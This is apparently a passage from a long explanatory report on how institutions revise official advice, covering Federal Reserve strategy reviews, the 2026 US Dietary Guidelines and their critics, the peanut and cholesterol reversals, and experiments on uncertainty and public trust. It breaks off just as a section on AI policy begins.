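| Employment | respond to "shortfalls" from the maximum | "shortfalls" removed; employment above the estimated maximum doesn't necessarily threaten price stability |
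| Maximum employment | a "broad-based and inclusive goal" | the highest level sustainable with stable prices |
| If the goals conflict | weigh employment shortfalls against inflation deviations | the "balanced approach" of the 2012 statement returns |
| Expected inflation | keep it well anchored at 2% | act forcefully to keep it anchored |
| Next review | in about five years | in about five years |

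Most of this returns to the 2012 strategy, but the FOMC kept a lesson from the 2010s and still doesn't want to raise rates just because unemployment is below an uncertain estimate of its sustainable level.

Powell said that people had misread "shortfalls" and that the Fed had never promised to stop acting in advance. The wording does allow his interpretation, but the misreading was understandable. In September 2020, Fed governor Lael Brainard had praised the new strategy for ending the presumption that the Fed should tighten "in anticipation of high inflation that is unlikely to materialize".

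Powell also called the deliberate overshoot "irrelevant", because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate. Fed economists similarly point out that nothing in the 2020 statement stopped the committee from responding forcefully, according to the summary of staff work in *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review of Its Monetary Policy* (Leduc, Paulson and colleagues, 2025). That is true of the Fed's response from 2022, but it is less persuasive about 2021, when Powell cited the conditions in the guidance as reasons not to raise the rate yet.

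### Does a review every five years correct errors?

The Fed designed its 2020 strategy for the low inflation of the previous decade, and inflation took off about seven months later. In 2025 it removed the parts designed for low inflation, three years after it had stopped acting on them. This record suggests that a review mostly brings the strategy document into line with what officials already believe because of recent events.

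Still, the 2025 review was more than an overcorrection, because the staff looked for strategies that work in a range of conditions, much like the model tests in section 5. They found that responding only to employment shortfalls makes inflation modestly higher in ordinary times and can make it jump when supply is constrained. Targeting average inflation has a clear advantage when interest rates are stuck at zero, they found, but a central bank with an ordinary inflation target can get most of the same benefit from well-designed forward guidance. If those results are right, the 2025 strategy should cope tolerably with a return to the near-zero rates of the 2010s.

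But that makes the design of forward guidance very important, and the review didn't look closely at it or at bond buying. The 2% target was also not a focus, according to the Federal Reserve's *2025 Review* (2025). The Fed rewrote the general strategy and spent less time on the specific promises that had slowed it down. In a better review, the Fed would ask how it would act under each new promise if the opposite problem appeared within a year. In 2020, that would have meant considering 5% inflation with employment still short of the Fed's goal, a case the guidance was poorly suited to.

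More frequent reviews might help, but they could also tempt the Fed to rewrite its strategy after every surprise. Kevin Warsh has announced that one meeting in 2027 and two in 2028 will deal only with strategy, without a vote on rates, according to NDTV Profit's *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027, Eyes Price Stability*.

### Warsh's task forces and the energy shock

Warsh didn't wait for the next review in 2030. The five task forces he set up in June 2026 have outside leaders, whom the Federal Reserve (2026) named on 9 July. Section 6 described the one on the Fed's bond holdings. The others are:

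- **inflation frameworks:** Greg Mankiw, William White and Thomas Sargent, whose simulation of the 1970s appears in section 3;
- **communications:** Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England;
- **data:** Raj Chetty, Kevin Murphy and Doug McMillon, the former head of Walmart;
- **productivity and jobs:** the investor Marc Andreessen, Asha Sharma of Microsoft and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic.

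Outsiders on the task forces may question assumptions that Fed economists share, as the staff needed someone to do in 2021. But Warsh chose these outsiders himself. Mena and Buchwald (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh names members of monetary policy task forces*, reported that several had worked alongside him and that Andreessen has known him for 30 years. Andreessen is helping to assess Warsh's argument that AI could raise productivity enough to justify lower rates.

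The panels were due to finish by the end of the year but worked out of public view until a symposium in mid-November. There, Warsh presented staff scenarios of how AI might affect the economy but called them illustrative, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*.

Meanwhile the war with Iran had raised energy prices, and the Fed faced a choice like the one in 2021. Central bankers often "look through" an energy shock, leaving rates alone because they expect it to pass. The FOMC held its rate in June, then raised it in September to 3.75–4%, the first rise in three years. The Korea Times' *Fed's Warsh sees US economic tailwinds, mum on rate-path view* (2026) reported that by October nearly all of Warsh's colleagues thought they would probably need to tighten further, though most wanted more data first. In mid-November investors expected another rise in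 December.

The Fed moved faster than in 2021, when inflation surged for a full year before the first rate rise. It had fewer reasons to hesitate, since its rate was well above zero, inflation had been above target for years, and it had no promises about rates or bonds to unwind first. Energy was also not the only pressure. John Williams, the head of the New York Reserve Bank, had warned in July that spending on AI could outrun supply and that the Fed shouldn't wait for that kind of inflation to pass. Warsh gives no guidance about future rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the September rise was a response to the war and how much to the investment boom. This matters because energy prices may fall without any help from the Fed, while strong demand probably won't ease on its own.

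## Who decides what changes in the US Dietary Guidelines every five years?

The secretaries of Health and Human Services and of Agriculture, who are political appointees, decide how much of the Advisory Committee's advice to include in the Dietary Guidelines. Secretaries left out parts of the committee's advice in 2015 and 2020, and rejected more than half of it in January 2026. US law requires the two departments to reissue the Guidelines at least every five years, whereas the Fed chooses to review its strategy about that often.

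### How an edition is made

The 1990 act sets the deadline and the standard of evidence, but it doesn't mention an Advisory Committee. Senate appropriators asked for one in 1980, after industry groups and some scientists criticised the first edition, and nine outside scientists began work in 1983. The procedure has changed several times since. As Barry describes it, it now runs roughly as follows:

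1. HHS and USDA choose the scientific questions. Each committee used to choose its own, but the departments took over after the 2015 edition. They received more than 1,400 public comments while choosing questions for the latest one.
2. The secretaries appoint the committee, which had 20 members last time. Candidates must first disclose their finances. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the committee needs a public charter and may only give advice.
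3. The members review the evidence for about two years, with help from USDA staff who specialise in systematic reviews. Subcommittees generally meet in private and the full committee in public.
4. The committee submits its report and the public comments on it. In the latest round people had 60 days, according to FoodNavigator-USA (2024), and could also speak at an online meeting on 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office.
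5. Staff of the two departments write the Dietary Guidelines. Federal scientists and outside experts check the draft, and the secretaries give final approval.

Because the act leaves "preponderance" undefined, the secretaries can reject a recommendation simply by judging that the evidence for it falls short.

### The redesign that the National Academies proposed

After the disputes over the 2015 edition, Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to examine the process. In 2017 the Academies called for a complete redesign of the process to make it more transparent and independent, according to *New Report Calls for Comprehensive Redesign of Process for Updating Dietary Guidelines*.

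The National Academies thought the five-year cycle was badly used, because a committee works for two years, the departments write for one, and little happens in the other two. They wanted to spread the work over the whole cycle and divide it among three groups. A standing group would watch for new evidence and choose topics, technical experts would advise on the reviews, and a scientific committee would interpret the results.

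The Academies also recommended that an outside body screen candidates for the committee and that the public see a provisional list with each person's conflicts of interest. The departments said they had too little time and money for outside screening, and they kept the list private to protect the candidates. In 2022 the Academies found that the departments hadn't created the three groups either. The departments had mostly followed another recommendation, to explain which of the committee's proposals they accepted, changed or dropped.

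Even the full redesign would have left the secretaries free to ignore the result.

### Sustainability in 2015, sugar and alcohol in 2020

The 2015 Advisory Committee had a subcommittee on food sustainability and safety. It favoured diets with more plants and fewer animal foods, partly because they do less environmental damage. The secretaries, Sylvia Burwell and Tom Vilsack, decided that the Dietary Guidelines were the wrong place for environmental policy and left sustainability out. Congress then limited the scope of the guidelines by law. The secretaries had a reasonable case that did not depend on disputing the committee's evidence, since the 1990 act requires "nutritional and dietary information".

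In 2020 the committee wanted to lower the limit on added sugar from 10% of calories to 6%, and the limit on alcohol for men from two drinks a day to one, the same as for women. The departments agreed that people should limit both, but said the preponderance of the evidence didn't support the new figures.

The committee had reached 6% by calculating how much sugar fits into a good diet. Nutritious foods use up about 85% of a person's calories, and if the rest is divided between solid fats and sugar as Americans typically divide it, sugar gets 6% of the total. On 2,000 calories a day, that is 120 calories, or 30 grams. The calculation doesn't show that someone who eats 40 grams will be less healthy than someone who eats 30, so the departments had a point. But the 10% limit they kept also came from a similar calculation, though the 2015 committee had backed it with strong evidence linking sugar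 to excess weight.

In 2026, HHS and USDA told people to eat no more than 10 grams of added sugar in a meal. For someone who eats three meals a day and no sweet snacks, that makes 30 grams, or 6% of the calories in a 2,000-calorie diet. The departments had rejected a 6% limit five years earlier, under the same president.

### What the departments rejected in 2026

The departments published their reasons for the 2026 edition in a separate report, the Scientific Foundation, which nine outside experts helped prepare. In it, HHS lists the Advisory Committee's 56 recommendations and marks 14 as adopted, 12 as partly adopted and 30 as rejected. Four of the 30 were only about names, such as whether consumers understand the label "Protein Foods". But nine would have shifted Americans' diets from animal foods towards plant foods, or from butter and whole milk towards vegetable oils and low-fat dairy.

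| | Advisory Committee, December 2024 | Dietary Guidelines, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | more beans, peas and lentils; less red and processed meat | protein at every meal, from animals and plants; 1.2–1.6 grams a day per kilogram of body weight |
| Saturated fat | below 10% of calories; replace it with unsaturated fat, mainly from plants | no more than 10% of calories; cook with olive oil, or with butter or beef tallow |
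| Dairy | low-fat or fat-free from the age of two | full-fat, three servings a day |
| Alcohol | consider the findings of two other expert groups | "consume less"; no number |
| Processed food | no clear guidance on ultra-processed food | avoid highly processed food that is salty or sweet |

Mondaq's *Digesting The New Dietary Guidelines With Key Takeaways For Regulated Entities* noted that the departments had removed the daily limit from the alcohol advice, so a man who cuts down from six drinks a day to five now follows the advice. HHS also marked the committee's recommendation on alcohol as rejected, although according to a note in the same report, the departments drew on a study by the National Academies, one of the two expert groups.

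The departments criticised the committee for not recommending clear limits on processed food, an omission that also disappointed health advocates. But the committee had graded the evidence linking ultra-processed food to body fat as only "limited", so its caution was consistent with its own standard.

### Two standards of proof

HHS argues that earlier editions relied too heavily on observational studies. It also objects to evidence based on indicators such as LDL cholesterol, because a better reading doesn't always mean less disease. It prefers randomised trials that measure illnesses and deaths.

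But the departments treat minimally processed food as the default and require strong causal evidence only for advice that might lead people to eat more highly processed food. Hegsted also shifted the burden of proof when he asked "why not?" in 1977, but he put it on people who defended the existing diet.

One argument for this default is that new ingredients deserve some suspicion, because trans fats were in American food for decades before researchers recognised the harm. The long history of eating butter and beef is weaker evidence that these foods are harmless, because heart disease mostly kills people at ages that few of our ancestors reached.

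The default also allows some advice to be adopted on weaker evidence. The official minimum for protein is 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, and American adults eat about 1 gram. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, the new goal is 84 to 112 grams a day, compared with about 70 at the current average. HHS relies on 30 trials, which lasted from 12 weeks to two years and mostly involved overweight people who were cutting calories. Two-thirds of the trials found a benefit, such as more fat lost or more muscle kept. These results are useful for dieters, but they don't show that more protein will make other people healthier. HHS itself lists body weight among the measures that can't substitute for disease outcomes. It also admits that most of the evidence against highly processed food is observational.

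HHS also had trouble defining "highly processed", which has no agreed definition. For its statistics, it combined the ultra-processed foods and cooking ingredients groups from Nova, the most widely used classification. Nova's cooking ingredients include butter and lard as well as sugar and oil. Taken literally, the departments' estimate that adults get 60% of their calories from highly processed food therefore counts butter, which the departments recommend for cooking.

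### A limit the departments' own review doesn't support

The committee and the departments disagreed most about the evidence on saturated fat, but they settled on the same limit. The committee found strong evidence that eating less saturated fat lowers the risk of cardiovascular disease. HHS instead looked at trials in which people replaced saturated fat with oils rich in linoleic acid, the main polyunsaturated fat in soybean and corn oil. It concluded with moderate certainty that the change made no difference to deaths, and had very little certainty about the effect on heart attacks.

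That conclusion depends on which trials count. HHS left out the Oslo Diet Heart Study, which people often cite in favour of vegetable oils. The treated group in Oslo also gave up hydrogenated margarine and ate sardines canned in cod liver oil, which gave them about 40 times as much omega-3 fat as Americans usually eat. Nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the vegetable oils, so HHS had a good reason to exclude the study.

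HHS gave more weight to the Sydney Diet Heart Study, in which more people died in the group that switched to safflower oil. But that trial has a similar problem, because the safflower margarine may have contained trans fats. Christopher Ramsden, the government scientist who compiled the data for the Scientific Foundation report, had led the work that recovered the Sydney results. Daisy Zamora, one of the nine experts, had worked on it with him. They know these trials unusually well, but they were assessing their own research.

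HHS concluded that trials show no benefit from eating less saturated fat than Americans now eat. If that is right, a 10% limit that most Americans already exceed seems to have no clear purpose. The departments may have kept the limit out of caution, since it governs school meals and removing it would be a bigger step than endorsing butter.

Section 1 showed how quickly whole milk and butter use up the saturated fat limit. Someone who drinks the milk but skips the butter still has about 8 grams left, enough for some olive oil, fish or chicken and an egg. HHS says that eating much less processed food will help people stay under the limit. That will work for someone who gets most of her saturated fat from biscuits and frozen pizza, but it won't help a school cook who already makes everything from scratch and serves whole milk.

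### Who liked the new advice

USDA's *Kennedy, Rollins Unveil Historic Reset of U.S. Nutrition Policy* (2026) presents the new edition as a return to common sense. The two secretaries' best argument is that people can remember "eat real food", whereas the previous edition ran to more than 160 pages. They are less convincing when they blame earlier editions for obesity, because most Americans never ate as those editions advised. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, also said the new advice would support farmers and ranchers. Supporting them is part of her job, but her statement gives critics a reason to ask whose interests the advice serves.

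Many critics liked the general message. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology praised the emphasis on vegetables, fruit and whole grains but warned about high-fat dairy and protein, according to Patient Care Online's *Updated Dietary Guidelines Emphasize Protein, Full-Fat Dairy, and Limits on Ultra-Processed Foods* (2026). Marion Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, called the advice on real food and ultra-processed food excellent and the protein advice unsubstantiated. (She also complained that the edition has no guideline for salt, but it does set a limit of 2,300 milligrams of sodium a day.)

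The American Society for Nutrition's *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* (2026) was also mixed. The society supported the broad eating pattern but called the message on saturated fat confusing. It mainly objected to the process, and feared that replacing the committee's review with a new one would make people trust nutrition science less. It had members on both the committee and the new panel, and defended both.

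In March, more than 200 doctors and researchers complained that most of the new reviews were narrative reviews, largely written by one person, according to Plant Based News' *US Doctors' Group Files Lawsuit Over ‘Industry-Influenced Dietary Guidelines’*. Narrative reviews have no fixed rules for choosing studies, so they are open to the selective citation seen in the dispute over salt. HHS had already said that a methods expert set the rules beforehand and that two independent reviewers checked each review. The National Academies had asked for this kind of outside peer review in 2017, but federal scientists checked the reviews for the 2020 edition instead.

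### Conflicts of interest, old and new

The nine experts disclosed their interests from the previous three years. Four had received money from beef, pork or dairy organisations. Three others had ties to companies or foundations connected with low-carbohydrate diets, supplements or infant formula. One of those three, Jeff Volek, co-founded Virta Health, which treats diabetes with a low-carbohydrate diet. The 2026 edition says that people with certain chronic diseases may do better on such a diet, but Volek's tie to the company doesn't prove that he influenced that sentence or that it is wrong. Industry pays for a lot of nutrition research, so a panel without such ties might lack some of the people who know the subject best.

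The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a group that promotes plant-based diets, has made the same complaint about the official committees, claiming that six of the 11 members of the 2000 committee had ties to the meat, dairy or egg industries. The group sued, and Nutrition Insight's *Physicians Committee sues US government over food industry influence in dietary guidelines* reports that a federal court agreed the government had broken the law. The 2000 edition still stayed in use until 2005. The group also sued over the 2010, 2015 and 2020 editions.

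The main difference in 2026 was that the departments did not reveal the experts' names, interests and conclusions until the day they released the new advice, so outsiders could not object before it took effect.

### The lawsuit of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 the Physicians Committee sued HHS and USDA in the federal district court in Washington. It alleges that the nine experts were an advisory committee under FACA, and that the departments broke the law by giving them no charter, public meetings or open records. *Physicians group sues USDA, HHS over Dietary Guidelines* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the group counts eight of the nine as having conflicts of interest and contrasts the panel's three months of work with more than two and a half years for the official process. The group wants the court to order the departments to release the panel's records, withdraw the 2026 edition and write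 a new one through a public process.

The case may depend on whether the nine were a committee. FACA applies to groups that advise the government collectively, but generally not to people who each give their own advice. HHS describes the nine as experts selected through federal contracting, and their reviews covered separate topics. If the court accepts that description, the claim could fail however serious the conflicts were. Even if the Physicians Committee wins, the court could order the release of records but leave the advice in place. News reports so far mention neither a ruling nor a reply from the departments.

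### What the deadline achieves

A fixed deadline makes officials reconsider advice they might otherwise leave alone. The National Academies concluded in 2002 that people should eat as little trans fat as possible, and the departments adopted this advice in the 2005 edition. In the 2015 edition, they added the limit on sugar and dropped the one on cholesterol, which section 12 covers.

Each deadline also gives the administration in office a chance to change the guidelines. This doesn't require a change of party, since in 2015 and 2020 the secretaries rejected advice from committees that their own administrations had appointed. But 2025 was the first time a new administration inherited a finished report from its predecessor's committee. Editions are due every five years and presidential terms last four, so an edition is due in an inauguration year only once every 20 years. This also happened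 in 1985 and 2005, but both times the president had just been re-elected.

The next committee could face the same problem. On the latest timetable, it would start work in early 2028, under the present administration, and report in late 2029 to the next president's secretaries. They could issue a new edition before receiving the report, because the act requires one at least every five years.

Congress could keep the deadline but make it harder to replace the scientific review along with the advice. It could require any second review to go through the same public process as the first, and require the secretaries to give a reason for each recommendation they reject. The 2026 table has a tick for every recommendation but no individual reasons. An elected government is entitled to reject scientists' advice, but if the secretaries gave their reasons, readers could see whether they disputed the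 evidence or accepted it and still preferred different advice.

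## What happens to public trust when official advice is reversed?

The American Society for Nutrition feared that people would trust nutrition science less after HHS and USDA set aside their own committee's review in January 2026. Whether that happens depends partly on what people conclude from the change. They may stop believing a particular claim, or doubt the competence or motives of the institution that made it. A father who learns that officials were wrong about peanuts may accept the new advice because a good trial supports it, think less of the officials' judgement, and still be sure they meant well. If he suspects that the peanut industry paid for the change, he may reject the new advice even though it is correct and he considers the officials competent.

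People can also trust a finding without trusting the advice based on it. *Intervening on Trust in Science to Reduce Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation* gives the example of someone who accepts that masks reduce the spread of a virus but doesn't accept that nearly everyone should wear one.

### Peanuts: a reversal with a trial behind it

Peanut allergy was becoming more common in the 1990s. In 1998, Britain's health department advised families with a history of allergy to keep peanuts away from their children until age three, and the American Academy of Pediatrics soon gave the same advice. *Dietary Approaches for Complementary Feeding* points out that no controlled study had shown early feeding to be risky. According to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*, the advice was withdrawn in 2009 for lack of evidence.

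By then researchers had noticed that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as in Israel, where babies ate peanut snacks early. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* explains that this comparison led to the Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial. The trial enrolled 640 British infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. Researchers had first given skin tests and excluded another 76 infants who reacted strongly, since they were probably allergic already. Half the families then fed their children at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, the amount in about three teaspoons of peanut butter, and the other half gave their children no peanuts. At age five, the children ate peanuts under supervision so that researchers could see who was allergic.

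| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five: avoided peanuts | Allergic at five: ate peanuts | Infants fed peanuts per allergy prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 13.7% | 1.9% | 8.5 |
| Weakly positive | 35.3% | 10.6% | 4 |
| All | 17.2% | 3.2% | 7.1 |

*Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, which allergy societies issued in 2015, contains the overall figures, and *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports the results by skin test. The protection lasted after the children had avoided peanuts for a year, and later follow-up also found it in adolescence. In 2017, American guidelines recommended peanuts for high-risk infants from four to six months of age.

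If LEAP is right, about one in seven high-risk infants whose parents followed the old advice developed a peanut allergy that early feeding would have prevented. That gives the public a strong reason to distrust the officials' competence. But the new claim was easy to believe because the trial had tested the disputed advice directly and the effect was very large.

Enough parents seem to have acted on the new peanut advice to make a difference. In October 2025 researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that new diagnoses of peanut allergy in children under three had fallen by about 27% after the 2015 guidance and by more than 40% after the 2017 guidelines. The medical records they used, from dozens of American practices, don't show what the children ate, so other changes may have contributed. *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions* seems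 to point the other way, but it counts emergency visits. These could rise among infants even if fewer children became allergic, because earlier feeding would bring first reactions forward into infancy.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary infants. A British trial called EAT gave several allergenic foods early to breastfed babies from the general population and found no significant benefit when it compared all the babies by the group they were assigned to. *Prenatal, Perinatal and Postnatal Exposures and Clinical Factors of Food Allergy Prevention* reports that 2.4% of children whose families managed to follow the plan developed a food allergy, compared with 7.3% in the other group. But those families may have differed in other ways, and a baby who reacts badly to a food is more likely to drop out of the plan.

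### Cholesterol: a limit that disappeared

In 1977 the Senate committee set a target of 300 mg of cholesterol a day, which later became part of the Dietary Guidelines. A large egg contains about 186 mg, so two eggs exceeded the limit. In 2015 the Advisory Committee decided not to renew it, because it saw "no appreciable relationship" between the cholesterol people eat and the cholesterol in their blood. It cited a 2013 review by American heart specialists, who had concluded only that there was too little evidence to tell whether eating less cholesterol lowers LDL.

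The US secretaries of agriculture and health dropped the numerical limit on dietary cholesterol from the 2015–2020 Dietary Guidelines for Americans, saying they lacked adequate evidence for one. But they still advised people to eat as little cholesterol as possible within a healthy diet. Many foods high in cholesterol are also high in saturated fat, though eggs and shellfish are exceptions. Someone who saw only the headlines could conclude that eggs were now harmless, while someone who read the whole edition could think the advice had become stricter.

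No trial like LEAP prompted this change. The departments had lost confidence in the old number without gaining much confidence in a replacement, which is harder to explain to the public than a trial showing that the advice was wrong. It also made their motives easier to suspect. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine sued in 2016, alleging that money from the egg industry had influenced the decision.

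Some people remember changes like this as inconsistency. In British focus groups described in *Why would I need more?* (2026), older adults said that changing guidelines had made them mistrust researchers and official bodies. A 75-year-old woman complained of hearing that a food is good for you and then "a year later, this is going to kill you", and a participant in an earlier study had made a similar complaint about eggs. These accounts are sincere, but people don't always know why they hold their attitudes. Newspapers had also changed their position on eggs far more often than the government had.

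### Central banks after the inflation of 2021–23

The survey data on trust in central banks is better. The Bank of England regularly asks the British public whether they are satisfied with how it sets interest rates to control inflation. In May 2022 dissatisfied people outnumbered satisfied people for the first time, and by August 2023, 40% were dissatisfied and 19% were satisfied. In the United States, Gallup asks how much confidence people have in the Fed's chairman to do or recommend the right thing for the economy. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence in Jerome Powell fell from 55% in 2021 to 36% in 2023.

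Both central banks had wrongly forecast that inflation would soon fade and then raised interest rates sharply. But the surveys don't show that the reversal caused the loss of trust. Prices had risen faster than many workers' pay, and people would have disliked that even if every forecast had been right. Higher interest rates also hurt borrowers. British inflation fell from 11.1% in October 2022 to below 7% in August 2023, yet satisfaction with the Bank kept falling, perhaps because more households were refinancing mortgages at higher rates.

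A comparison with someone who doesn't set interest rates helps a little. On the same Gallup question, confidence in President Joe Biden fell from 57% to 35%, slightly more than confidence in Powell. That suggests that much of Powell's fall reflected a general unhappiness about the economy. (Biden isn't a perfect comparison, since he too had said in 2021 that the price rises were temporary.)

Trust may also fall simply because it started unusually high. In Germany, trust in science rose steeply when the pandemic began and had slipped back a little by November 2020, according to *An anchor in troubled times*. Any change in official advice during that period would have come just before a fall in trust, whether or not it caused the fall.

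Americans' long-run inflation expectations stayed close to 2%, as section 10 described, so people seem to have kept believing that the Fed would control inflation even as their opinion of its chair fell. That belief probably matters more to a central bank than approval, because it affects the prices people charge and the pay they ask for.

A poll on the 2026 Dietary Guidelines would be even harder to interpret, because many people's answers would depend on what they think of Donald Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ConsumerAffairs' *Nutrition group backs new dietary guidelines but is concerned about the process* reported the American Society for Nutrition's warning, which is a prediction by an organisation with a stake in the old process. Testing that prediction would take more than one poll.

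### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning what each person sees. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 4,249 people short news texts about topics such as unemployment and migration. Some people saw only a figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

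The table shows how much trust fell compared with giving the figure alone, using pooled results from four experiments. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Uncertainty in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

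Giving a range barely reduced people's trust in the source. They trusted the number slightly less, which is reasonable if they had thought it was exact. The vague sentence reduced trust more, perhaps because it didn't indicate how wrong the figure might be. People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

The researchers then tested a real BBC News article about unemployment on 1,531 readers, and giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in either the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found much the same result as the laboratory experiments.

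Averages hide some disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier American research on environmental risks, giving a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of participants, but dishonest and incompetent to 8% to 20%. More importantly, all of these experiments used estimates of present facts, and nobody later told the participants that an estimate had been wrong.

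### When the forecast turns out wrong

Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, came closer to studying a reversal. In May and June 2020, they ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on models that projected the spread of COVID-19. Alarming accounts of what might happen raised support by 21% for using the models to guide policy, according to Cornell University's summary, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). But Kreps and Kriner warned that if projections are later reversed, this gain may shrink and trust in science may fall.

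Who raised the doubts also mattered. A disparaging quotation about the models from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, cut support for using them by 13%, while criticism from Republicans had no effect. People apparently expected Republicans to attack the models and so learned little from their criticism.

Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey tested the effect of a change of position more directly. In April 2020 they showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of coronavirus deaths, and reminded a random group of them that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. People who saw the reminder changed their own estimates less in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government. An earlier statement can therefore lead people to discount better information, even when that information comes from a different part of the government.

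Admitting uncertainty at the start should reduce the trust an agency loses if it later reverses its advice. As a hypothetical example, suppose people think an agency is equally likely to be careful or careless. When careful agencies give advice confidently, they are wrong about 10% of the time, and careless ones about 40%. After one reversal, the chance that this agency is careful drops from 50% to 20%. But suppose it had called the advice tentative, and careful agencies are wrong about 35% of the time on such advice, while careless ones are still wrong about 40% of the time. The chance would then drop only to 47%.

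*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports an experiment with 2,165 people in Britain in December 2020, as the first COVID-19 vaccines were arriving. Participants read about an imaginary vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects, while others also saw a range, with or without an explanation of why nobody could be exact. Later in the survey, all but a comparison group learned that the vaccine had done worse than estimated, at the bad end of the range.

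Seeing a range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine at the start. After bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were significantly more willing to have it than people who had seen only the estimate. The result after bad news about side effects was similar but not quite significant. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say that the news was what they had expected, but in most comparisons they didn't rate the vaccine as any safer or more effective.

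These results are encouraging but modest. The bad news lowered willingness by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, so there was little damage to prevent. The two stages were minutes apart, and the researchers didn't measure trust in the institution. The new result also fell just inside the range. If it had fallen outside, as the Bank of England's November 2026 inflation projection fell outside its July scenarios, giving a range might not have helped, or might even have made the error look worse.

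### Conflicting news about food

People usually hear about a change in dietary advice amid years of contradictory stories about coffee, wine and fat, rather than as one clear announcement. Rebekah Nagler, who studies health communication at the University of Minnesota, analysed a survey of 631 Americans and found that 72% reported at least a medium amount of exposure to such contradictions, according to InSight+ (2014). People with more exposure were more confused about what to eat and more inclined to think that scientists keep changing their minds. But confusion may also lead people to notice or remember more contradictions.

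Nagler also worked on an online experiment in February 2018 that avoided that problem. The researchers randomly assigned 901 Americans to read two articles that contradicted each other about low-fat and low-carbohydrate diets, two that both criticised one of those diets, two on smoking and sunburn, or nothing. On a five-point scale, confusion averaged 3.15 among people who read the contradictory articles and 2.45 among those who read nothing. Hostility to nutrition science averaged 2.93 and 2.63 in the same two groups, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

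But hostility was almost as high, at 2.80 to 2.88, among people who read two articles that agreed. Contradiction added to the confusion, whereas the hostility may have come mostly from reading that a familiar diet was useless or harmful. An agency that reverses its advice has to deliver that kind of message, even if its statements are consistent.

The damage can spread to advice that isn't in dispute. The University of Minnesota reported that in a later experiment by Nagler's team, people who had first seen conflicting health news were more resistant to campaigns for widely recommended behaviour. The effect may also depend on where the conflicting information comes from. Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson surveyed 676 people in Britain for *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* (2021). They found that conflicting information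 from health professionals was associated with more hostility, while conflicting information from television and online news was associated with more confusion. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether the conflicting information came before the hostility or confusion.

### How to revise advice

The best-supported practice is to give a numerical range with the original advice. This reduces trust only slightly at the time and may limit the harm if the estimate proves too optimistic. The 1998 peanut advice included no numerical estimate, but officials could have told parents that no trial had tested it.

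Giving reasons for a change is sensible, though the evidence for it is thinner. Stedtnitz and colleagues found no clear benefit from explaining why an estimate was uncertain, although explaining uncertainty is different from explaining why advice has changed. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public trusts researchers more when they criticise their own work and say they intend to reform. But it also describes an earlier experiment in which people trusted psychology less after hearing about planned reforms, possibly because they were surprised that the field didn't already work that way.

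*From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) recommends telling people in advance what evidence would change the advice. That should make a later revision look planned rather than like a retreat, but the proposal still needs testing. It could also backfire if officials don't act when the evidence arrives. Powell said in August 2021 what would make him worry about inflation, but the Fed waited until March 2022 to raise interest rates.

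Openness about disagreement is riskier. Reviews that Stedtnitz and colleagues summarise found that people react worst when uncertainty comes from experts disagreeing, and much better when it comes from limited data. That counts against section 9's suggestion that dietary panels publish their members' scores, at least if the only aim is to keep trust high. Recommending precautions may help. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian study of an imaginary microbe in tap water, in which people trusted the government slightly more when it treated a disputed danger as a possible risk and recommended precautions. But the peanut advice was a precaution too, and the study didn't test how people would react if a precaution turned out to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

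Few of these experiments separate motives from competence, and people may not separate them much either. In the BBC test, readers rated the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness separately, and the two ratings correlated at 0.80. But the statisticians had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about unemployment. Where people suspect that an industry paid for the change, as the Physicians Committee did over cholesterol, a range or a clear explanation may not help much, because they would doubt the people giving it.

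## What can AI policy take from diet and monetary policy?

When HHS and USDA set aside their own committee's review, outsiders could read most of the studies and dispute the result. Outsiders often can't do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the most capable systems hold much of the evidence and publish only part of it. Governments are writing rules for these systems while researchers still disagree about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

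### What researchers still dispute

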